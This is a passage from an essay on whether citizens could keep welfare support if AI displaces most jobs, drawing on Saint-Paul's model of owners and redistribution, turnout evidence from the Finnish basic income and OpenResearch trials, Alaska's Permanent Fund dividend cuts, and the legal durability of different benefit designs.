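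Hall does not think AI companies can settle the matter in advance by offering wealth funds and shorter working weeks. He compares their proposals to a settlement offer in a negotiation that has not begun, and points out that Franklin Roosevelt designed the New Deal under pressure from strikes and from politicians who wanted something more radical. He wants the companies to publish better data on job losses and commit now to sharing profits if unemployment reaches a set level. That commitment would help only if somebody could still enforce it once unemployment reached that level.

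### Would owners need customers?

Business owners might seem to have a reason to keep people well off, since they need customers. Saint-Paul (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Collapse of Consumer Society, and Oligarchy*, tests this idea with a model in which the owners of mass-production firms control policy. In the model, people buy goods in a fixed order, starting with necessities, and stop when their money runs out.

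Suppose AI has replaced all skilled staff and everyone earns $100 from simple work. Each good sells for $10 and costs $5 to make. Everyone buys goods in the same order and can afford only the first ten, so the firm that makes the twelfth sells nothing. Its owner would like the government to take a third of all profits and share the money out equally. Each person would then receive $20 and could buy twelve goods, and the twelfth firm would make $3.33 per customer after tax.

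The firms that make the first ten goods already sell to everyone, so they would gain no sales, and the tax would cut their profit from $5 a customer to $3.33. Profits across all the firms would fall from $50 a customer to $40. Owners as a group cannot get richer by giving people money to spend, because every $10 they hand over comes back as sales of goods that cost them $5 to make. An owner gains only when the others pay most of the tax. Saint-Paul finds that people would get a basic income if one maker of luxuries could set policy, but that if the owners competed by lobbying, the makers of necessities would win and there would be no redistribution.

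Some owners might instead want to keep AI out of the workplace, so that well-paid staff could keep buying their products. Saint-Paul finds that this makes sense for certain luxury producers if the government cannot collect enough tax to fund a basic income. Owners would therefore disagree, and citizens could look for allies among them, as opponents of the New Poor Law did among northern mill owners.

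The model gives workers no vote and assumes that everyone can still earn something. If people had no earnings, they would buy nothing and there would be no profits to tax. But Drago and Laine think the economy could carry on without workers. Owners would trade land, energy, computing power and robots among themselves and pursue their own projects, such as settling Mars.

### The old levers after displacement

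The methods that won the poor better terms would not all fail at once. The order below is a judgement about which would fail first, because nobody knows how fast AI will replace people in each role.

| Lever | What gave it force before 1948 | What would weaken it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual insurance | Contributions from wages | Members losing their wages | Soon after widespread job losses |
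| Strikes | Employers losing output | AI and robots doing the strikers' jobs | One occupation at a time, with physical work probably last |
| Riot and protest | Fear of disorder | Cheap surveillance and automated policing | Already under way in some countries |
| Paying tax | Little direct force for the poor, who paid little | Revenue moving from wages to capital | Gradually, as wages shrink |
| Military service | The need for mass armies | Autonomous weapons | Later, because forces still need people to supply and repair them |
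| Elite allies | Owners and officials with different interests | Elites no longer needing workers, or uniting around AI | Uncertain |
| The vote | Parties competing for poorer voters | Money in politics, and decisions moving to bodies that voters do not control | Probably the last to disappear on paper |

New jobs might not restore the power of strikes. *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* considers a future in which people move into work that customers want a human to do, such as the arts, hospitality and personal training. It argues that these workers would still be weak, because little would happen if every podcaster went on strike. This does not apply to all such jobs, since a strike by nurses or carers would matter far more. The essay also observes that France gets about 80% of its output from services, yet strikes in the rest of the economy can still paralyse the country. Everyone else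 therefore benefits from the leverage of lorry drivers and dockers, until machines can do their work.

Workers who keep bargaining power may use it for themselves. American dockworkers who went on strike in 2024 demanded a total ban on automated cranes, gates and lorries. According to Dorrell, they won protection against fully automated equipment but not a total ban. That saved their own jobs but did not help people who had already lost theirs. Victorian craftsmen similarly insured themselves and looked down on paupers.

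Of these changes, surveillance has gone furthest. Carvalho cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology, and that the technology reduces unrest. *Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* reports that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI surveillance in 2019. Protests would be harder to organise where the police could identify everyone who attended. But the unemployed marchers of 1935 won because MPs took up their cause, and such peaceful protest could still work in a country where the police obey the law.

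Changes in weapons have shifted power between rulers and their people before. The Intelligence Curse gives the example of bronze, so scarce that only a small warrior elite could carry it. Iron was plentiful enough to arm whole armies, and power spread more widely once rulers depended on those armies. Autonomous weapons could reverse that change if a few people could command them.

The vote is harder to judge, because no country has been a democracy in which most people's work was unwanted. Among smaller groups in Britain, the handloom weavers were neither needed nor able to vote, and they got no lasting support. The unemployed of the 1930s were not needed either, but they could vote, and they did much better. However, they voted in a country where other workers could strike, most revenue came from people, and the army needed recruits. These conditions would also hold during the first years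 of displacement, when citizens' votes would probably win the most.

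## Which forms of support can recipients defend?

If citizens won terms early in a displacement, the design of the support would partly determine how long they kept them. Some programmes have turned their recipients into voters whom politicians are afraid to upset, while others have convinced recipients that nobody will listen to them. Legislators also decide whether a later government can cut a payment in an ordinary budget.

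### What claimants learn from the welfare office

Britain stopped taking the vote from people on relief in 1918, but the way a benefit office treats claimants can still discourage them from voting. In *Lessons of Welfare*, the political scientist Joe Soss (1999) interviewed recipients of two American programmes. Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC) paid cash to poor parents, mostly single mothers, and caseworkers could call them in, question them and stop their money. Social Security Disability Insurance went to people who had paid into it through their jobs, and officials mostly left them alone once they had qualified. The AFDC mothers tended to conclude that complaining achieved nothing and might annoy a caseworker, and assumed the rest of government worked the same way. In survey data, AFDC recipients voted less than otherwise similar people, while disability recipients did not.

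Hirvonen, Schafer and Tukiainen (2024) note in *Policy feedback and voter turnout* that AFDC recipients rated their own political abilities higher than other citizens rated theirs, because they were proud of having mastered a difficult system. But they did not expect officials to respond. In 1996 Congress replaced AFDC with a stricter, time-limited programme.

Social Security, the American state pension, had the opposite effect. Workers earn it through payroll taxes, and almost everyone receives it in old age. In *Policy makes Politics*, the political scientist Andrea Campbell explains that existing programmes give people a stake in politics and affect their capacity to act on it. She studied older Americans, who were less politically active than younger adults in the 1950s but became the most active age group as Congress extended and raised pensions. Richer people take part more on most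 issues, but Campbell found that on Social Security, poorer pensioners, who depended on it most, were more likely to take part than richer ones.

Older Americans also became healthier and better educated in these decades, so pensions were not the only cause. But in May 1981, when the Reagan administration proposed an almost immediate cut for people who retired early, many people protested, and eight days later the Senate passed a resolution against it by 96 votes to 0. Congress did cut Social Security in 1983, when the program was close to running out of money, but it raised the retirement age so gradually that the change affected nobody born before 1938.

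### More money or fewer conditions

Soss's two groups differed in age, income and work history as well as in how officials treated them. A Finnish trial isolated the effect of conditions much better. In 2017 and 2018 the government paid a basic income of €560 a month to 2,000 randomly chosen unemployed people. The other 173,222 people in the study received about the same amount in unemployment benefits, but their benefits stopped if they found a job, and officials could penalise them if they stopped looking for work.

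Hirvonen and colleagues matched both groups to official voting records. Turnout in the 2017 local elections was 36% in the comparison group and about 3 percentage points higher among people on the basic income, or roughly 60 extra voters among the 2,000. The effect was 6 to 8 points among people who vote only sometimes, and it persisted in national elections after the payments had ended. It came from people who stayed unemployed. They had no more money than before, but they no longer had to satisfy an official. People who found a job, and so received the payment on top of their wages, did not vote more. The comparison between people who found work and those who didn't is less reliable because the researchers did not choose who found work. In surveys, people on the basic income trusted politics more and believed more strongly that they could influence it.

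Some supporters of work requirements, notably the political scientist Lawrence Mead, argue that supervising recipients draws them into civic life. The Finnish result contradicts this, at least in a country where claiming benefits carries little stigma. The recipients who stayed unemployed also looked for work about as hard as the comparison group.

Money without any change in conditions had no such effect in the largest recent American trial. OpenResearch, a research group partly funded by Sam Altman, had charities give $1,000 a month to 1,000 low-income adults for three years and $50 a month to 2,000 others. According to OpenResearch's *Key Findings*, the larger payment did not change voting, party loyalty, trust in institutions or support for democracy. Richer Americans vote more than poorer ones, and *The Causal Effects of Income on Political Attitudes and Behavior*, the academic paper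 on the trial, rules out an effect on voting as large as that gap would predict. It also finds some evidence that recipients came to see work as more important, including as a condition for government help.

Together, the two trials suggest that turnout depends more on the terms of a payment and who makes it than on the amount. Other studies, however, do find an effect of money.

- James, Rivera and Smith (2022), in *Cash Transfers and Voter Turnout*, used changes in the yearly dividend that Alaska pays its residents a month before elections. A dividend 10% larger, about $180, raised turnout in elections for governor by 1.4 points, with the largest effects among young, poor and minority voters. This cannot hold for large changes, since doubling the dividend would then add 14 points.
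- *Family Income and the Intergenerational Transmission of Voting Behavior* followed American families who received unconditional payments. Children from poorer families voted more as adults, though their parents did not.
- When Oregon and other states extended Medicaid, turnout rose, but after the national expansion of 2014 the effect soon faded.
- In a large Italian city, Schafer and colleagues (2021), in *Making Unequal Democracy Work*, matched tax records to voting records and found that turnout fell by 3 points when a household stopped earning any taxable income.

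The fall in turnout in the Italian study is about the same size as the rise in the Finnish study. People who lose their work to AI might therefore vote less when they most need to, and unconditional support might offset much of that, though the two studies cover different countries and elections.

### What voters do when support falls

Britain cut benefits for people of working age from 2010. According to Thiemo Fetzer, in *Did austerity cause Brexit?* (2019), real welfare spending fell by about 16% per head and education spending by 19%, while pension spending rose. Pensioners vote at much higher rates than young or poor people, which probably helped protect their pensions. The Welfare Reform Act of 2012 cost the average working-age adult about £440 a year, with local averages ranging from £177 in the City of London to £914 in Blackpool, because poor areas had more claimants.

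Fetzer compared how votes changed in districts with larger and smaller cuts. He estimates that austerity raised the vote share of the UK Independence Party (UKIP), which campaigned to leave the European Union, by 3.5 to 11.9 percentage points. Since Leave won the 2016 referendum with 51.9%, he concludes that Remain could have won without the cuts. This conclusion is the least secure part of the argument because it assumes that the effect on UKIP's vote carried over to the referendum.

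His data on individuals bear more directly on whether recipients can defend their support. People who had lost benefits were more likely than before to say that officials did not care, that they had no say in what the government did, and that their vote was unlikely to make a difference. Tenants whose housing benefit was cut because they had a spare room, under what was known as the bedroom tax, fell behind with their rent and moved towards UKIP, which had promised to abolish the tax. Their choice was therefore not irrational, but leaving the European Union did not restore the benefit.

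Generous support may not prevent this kind of anger. *Did State Responses to Automation Matter for Voters?* (Gingrich 2019) pooled 20 waves of an international survey and compared countries by how they compensated workers for technological change, for example with early retirement benefits, public services or job protection. Workers exposed to that change were more likely to vote for the mainstream left and also more likely to vote for right-wing populists. Compensation had little effect on either tendency, and where it mattered it strengthened both. Governments may have spent more where workers were already angrier, which would hide some of the benefit.

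According to the Institute for the Future of Work's summary of her argument, losing income pushes voters to the left, while losing status pushes them towards the populist right. A cash payment addresses only the loss of income. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India, and found that a fifth of workers would keep their jobs even if guaranteed 120% of their salary to leave. Among people who expected AI to damage jobs in their industry, those who valued work for its purpose, company or status showed the steepest rise in the belief that the political system was "rigged". Most respondents had not experienced the future they were asked about.

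AI has not had the same electoral effect so far. In *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption*, Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues (2025) found that AI adoption moved American voters towards the Democrats in 2020 and 2024. They attribute this partly to improving local economies, so the finding is weak evidence of how people would vote after widespread job losses.

### Alaska's dividend

Alaska has paid nearly every resident an equal sum each year since 1982, the longest-running payment of this kind. The money comes from the Alaska Permanent Fund, a public wealth fund that voters created in 1976 by amending the state constitution. At least a quarter of the state's income from oil and mineral leases and royalties goes into the fund. Under the amendment, the state may only invest this principal, but the legislature may spend the investment earnings.

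State law sets the formula for Alaska's Permanent Fund dividend, which the Alaska Supreme Court described in *Wielechowski v. State of Alaska* (2017). Officials add up the fund's net income over five years, take 21% of it, and divide half of that among everyone eligible. If the fund earned $20 billion over five years, 21% would be $4.2 billion, and dividing half of that among 600,000 people would give each $3,500. The legislature originally wanted to pay long-standing residents more, but the US Supreme Court ruled in 1982 that this violated equal protection.

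In 2016, after oil prices had collapsed, the legislature approved $1.362 billion for dividends under the formula. Governor Bill Walker vetoed almost half of it, leaving $695.65 million, and each resident received $1,022. An override required three-quarters of the legislature, so a governor and 16 of the 60 legislators could halve a payment to the whole population. *Alaska Supreme Court upholds Gov. Walker's 2016 veto* (Anchorage Daily News, 2017) reports that Walker said he had not enjoyed the veto but felt he had no choice.

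Bill Wielechowski, a state senator, and two former legislators sued. They argued that the 1976 amendment let the legislature permanently commit the fund's income to dividends, without a yearly vote or the risk of a veto. The court disagreed because Alaska's constitution forbids reserving state revenue for a particular purpose, and it held that the amendment exempts only money going into the fund. It ruled that the dividend therefore "must compete for annual legislative funding just as other state programs" (quoted in iNFOnews).

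Legislators have set the amount themselves ever since, although the formula remains in state law.

| Year | Dividend under the formula | Amount paid | Share paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | About $2,000 | $1,022 | 51% |
| 2019 | About $3,000 | $1,600 | 53% |
| 2025 | About $3,800 | $1,000 | 26% |
| 2026 | About $3,900 | $1,200, including $200 for energy costs | 31% |

The dividend was an easy target because Alaska has no state income tax or sales tax. In 2018 the legislature also began using the fund's earnings to pay for public services, and they now cover 50% to 60% of the state's operations in an ordinary year, according to the Chilkat Valley News. *PFD cuts leave money on the table* (Keithley, 2026), a column by a campaigner for larger dividends, puts the amount withheld in 2026 at $1.8 billion. It cites the economist Matthew Berman, who calls such cuts the most regressive tax ever proposed.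 Everyone loses the same number of dollars. In 2026 a family of four lost about $10,800, which is 27% of a $40,000 income but under 3% of a $400,000 income.

Alaskans responded to the cuts in 2018 by electing Mike Dunleavy governor on a promise to pay the full dividend and repay what had been cut. The Watson Institute's *What if we just give people money?* describes the contest as a vote on one question: "Do you want a bigger check or not?" In January 2019 he proposed to spread the back payments over three years (Office of the Alaska Governor). To afford the full dividend without new taxes, he also proposed deep cuts to public services. The legislature reversed many of these cuts and paid a smaller dividend (Alaska Public Media, *Even before vetoes, poll by anti-tax Gov. Dunleavy shows Alaskans narrowly favoring*, 2019). Dunleavy proposed the full dividend in all eight of his budgets, and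 the legislature rejected it every time (Sabbatini, *First the House budget had no PFD*, 2026).

Alaskans say they value the dividend highly. *Executive Summary of Findings from a Survey of Alaska Voters* (Harstad 2017) reports a poll of 1,004 voters for the Economic Security Project, which promotes guaranteed income. Respondents agreed by 84% to 5% that residents were entitled to an equal share of the fund's earnings, and 74% thought millionaires should receive it too. Asked to choose, 58% preferred a state tax to spending the fund on services, and 27% preferred spending the fund.

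Alaskans look less willing to pay in other polls. In 2025, Data for Progress's *Oil Taxes, Rural Subsistence, Public School Funding* found that opponents of a state income tax outnumbered supporters by 37 points, and only 39% supported a sales tax. AARP, an organisation for older Americans, found that its Alaskan members supported capping the dividend to protect services, by 15 points. Harstad made people choose between a tax and the dividend, while Data for Progress asked about each tax separately, so both results may be accurate. Most Alaskans seem to want both the dividend and the services without new taxes on themselves, so legislators can cut the dividend without facing a united majority.

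Paying nearly everyone therefore did not protect the amount, but it may have protected the payment from being abolished. No legislature has ended it, and the rule that the principal cannot be spent without a constitutional amendment helped the fund reach $83 billion by 2025. Alaska is a mild test because most recipients have other income and could absorb the loss. People living entirely on such a payment would have far more reason to vote on that issue alone, and would find a two-thirds cut much harder to bear.

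### Do universal programmes protect the poor better?

The sociologists Walter Korpi and Joakim Palme gave the classic argument for universal programmes in 1998. Using household surveys from 11 rich countries in the 1980s, they found that the countries that aimed benefits most narrowly at the poor reduced inequality least, and called this the paradox of redistribution. A targeted programme gives the poor a larger share of a smaller budget. For example, the poor would get 80 from an 80% share of a budget of 100, but 100 from a 25% share of a budget of 400 that also covered the middle class.

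Korpi and Palme's result does not straightforwardly favour a basic income. The countries that did best paid benefits in proportion to past earnings, on top of a basic minimum. Korpi and Palme thought that equal payments for everyone would be too low for the middle class, who would buy private insurance and lose interest in the public scheme. That reasoning would matter less if few people had earnings to insure.

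Later research weakened the evidence for the paradox. Lane Kenworthy found that the link between universal benefits and redistribution had faded by the 2000s. In 2013, Ive Marx and colleagues studied a larger group of countries and found that targeting was no longer associated with less redistribution, and was sometimes associated with more where budgets were large. Olivier Jacques and Alain Noël replied in 2018 that the paradox still held if researchers measured universality by how programmes worked, such as how much spending was means-tested, instead of by who ended up with the money. All these studies compare small numbers of countries that differ in many other ways, including the strength of their unions.

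Americans had a similar argument. The American Prospect's *Sustainable Social Policy* argued for fighting poverty without programmes aimed only at the poor, because the anti-poverty programmes of the 1960s had provoked a backlash. Robert Greenstein, who ran a research centre on programmes for low-income people, replied that several targeted programmes had grown in the 1980s, including food stamps and tax credits for low-paid workers. The record since then supports both sides. Congress abolished AFDC, whose recipients were few and unpopular. Food benefits and Medicaid survived, Medicaid partly because hospitals and nursing homes also depend on it, but Congress has since added stricter work rules to both.

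The number of people who need support may matter more than whether a programme is formally universal. A means-tested payment that 5% of adults relied on would be vulnerable, as AFDC was. If 60% of adults relied on it, its recipients would be a majority of potential voters, and cutting it would be about as risky for politicians as cutting a universal payment. Universal support is therefore most useful early in a displacement, when people who have lost their jobs are still a minority and need allies who still have jobs.

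### Could generous payments buy silence?

People who depend on a payment may hesitate to criticise whoever provides it. The economist Huet-Vaughn cites a study by Marco Manacorda and colleagues of a cash programme in Uruguay that made recipients 11 to 13 percentage points more likely to favour the government paying them. In the OpenResearch trial, recipients became slightly warmer towards their state's governor, who had nothing to do with the money. In *AI Is Reshaping Work. Economic Security Must Evolve Too*, Mureithi (2026) warns that technology companies could use a guaranteed payment to win public acceptance while a few people kept the ownership and the profits. Rulers of some oil states have used oil money in a similar way.

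But supporting a government that raised one's income is ordinary democratic behaviour, and the evidence does not show recipients participating less in politics. The Finnish recipients voted more, and the OpenResearch recipients voted as much as before. In Alaska the dividend has probably made voters more demanding. The objection is stronger when applied to what voters demand. Dunleavy's campaign drew attention away from schools and ferries and towards the size of the cheque, and the Chilkat Valley News reports that since 2020 legislators have approved larger dividends in election years. Voters focused on next year's payment might think less about who owned the AI systems that funded it.

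The danger is greater when the payer can choose who receives the money, as a company making voluntary gifts could, because critics of the payer would have reason to fear losing their payments. Equal payments under published rules remove that threat to individuals, though a government could still threaten to cut everyone's payment.

### Who could take each kind of support away?

Officials can shrink means-tested aid without changing the law, by asking for more forms or interviews. In 1970 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* that officials must offer recipients a hearing before stopping their welfare payments. The ruling protects individuals from mistakes, but it could not stop Congress from abolishing the welfare programme in 1996.

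Contributory insurance feels safer to recipients because they have paid for it, but its legal protection is also weak. In *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960), the Supreme Court held that Congress could stop the pension of Ephram Nestor, an immigrant who had paid in for 19 years before the government deported him for past membership in the Communist Party. Pensioners' votes have protected Social Security more than the courts have. Mass displacement would weaken this model because fewer people would pay in or qualify.

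Governments can quietly cut universal payments. In 2011 the British government froze child benefit, which then went to all families with children, so inflation reduced its value each year. In 2013 it began to take the money back from higher earners, which left the benefit with fewer well-off defenders.

Owning shares or savings individually gives people a property right, which courts usually protect better than a benefit. Yet in 2010 the Hungarian government told about three million members of private pension funds to move their savings to the state or lose future state pension rights, and nearly all complied. Owners may also sell their assets, as many Russians quickly did with the privatisation vouchers they received in the early 1990s, some for very little. Some current proposals would prevent this by making shares unsellable, but the companies' managers or majority owners could still withhold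 dividends.

A constitutional right to support is formally the hardest to remove, but courts have been reluctant to say how much support it guarantees. New York's constitution has required the state to support the needy since 1938. In 1977 the state's highest court ruled that legislators could not refuse aid to people they accepted were needy, but could decide how much to give. Germany's constitutional court went further in 2010, when it made parliament recalculate basic benefits by an open and consistent method because the constitution guarantees a dignified minimum. In 2019 it ruled that officials generally could not cut the standard allowance by more than 30% as a penalty. It left an exception for people who refuse a real job that would support them, but this would seldom apply if there were few such jobs.

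The table ranks the designs roughly from easiest to hardest to take away. The ranking is a judgement that assumes courts and elections still work.

| Design | Who could cut it, and how | What recipients could do |
|---|---|---|
| Means-tested aid | Legislators, by ordinary law; officials, by making claims harder | Appeal individual decisions; vote, though often as a small minority |
| Universal payment from taxes | Legislators, in a yearly budget or by letting inflation reduce it | Vote as a majority, if they agree on who should pay |
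| Dividend from a public wealth fund | Legislators or a governor, in the budget; spending the principal may take an amendment | Vote; sue if the law fixes the payout beyond the reach of the budget |
| Contributory insurance | Legislators, by ordinary law, usually with long notice; falling wages, with no vote at all | Organise around what they have paid in |
| Individually owned shares | Legislators, through taxes or forced transfers; managers, by withholding dividends | Sue over property; vote as shareholders if the shares allow it |
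| Constitutional right | A special majority, by amendment; courts, by reading the right narrowly | Sue; vote against an amendment |

Designs can also be combined. The principal of Alaska's fund has lasted because voters protected it in the constitution, but the dividend has no such protection and has shrunk as a result. Wielechowski said after the ruling that the constitution should protect the dividend too, which would take two-thirds of each house of the legislature and a majority of voters. Legislators could then not reduce the dividend when oil prices collapsed, so they would have to raise taxes or cut schools and health care instead. A fixed share of the fund's value would be easier to sustain than a fixed sum, because the payment would fall automatically in bad years and no one could divert the rest.
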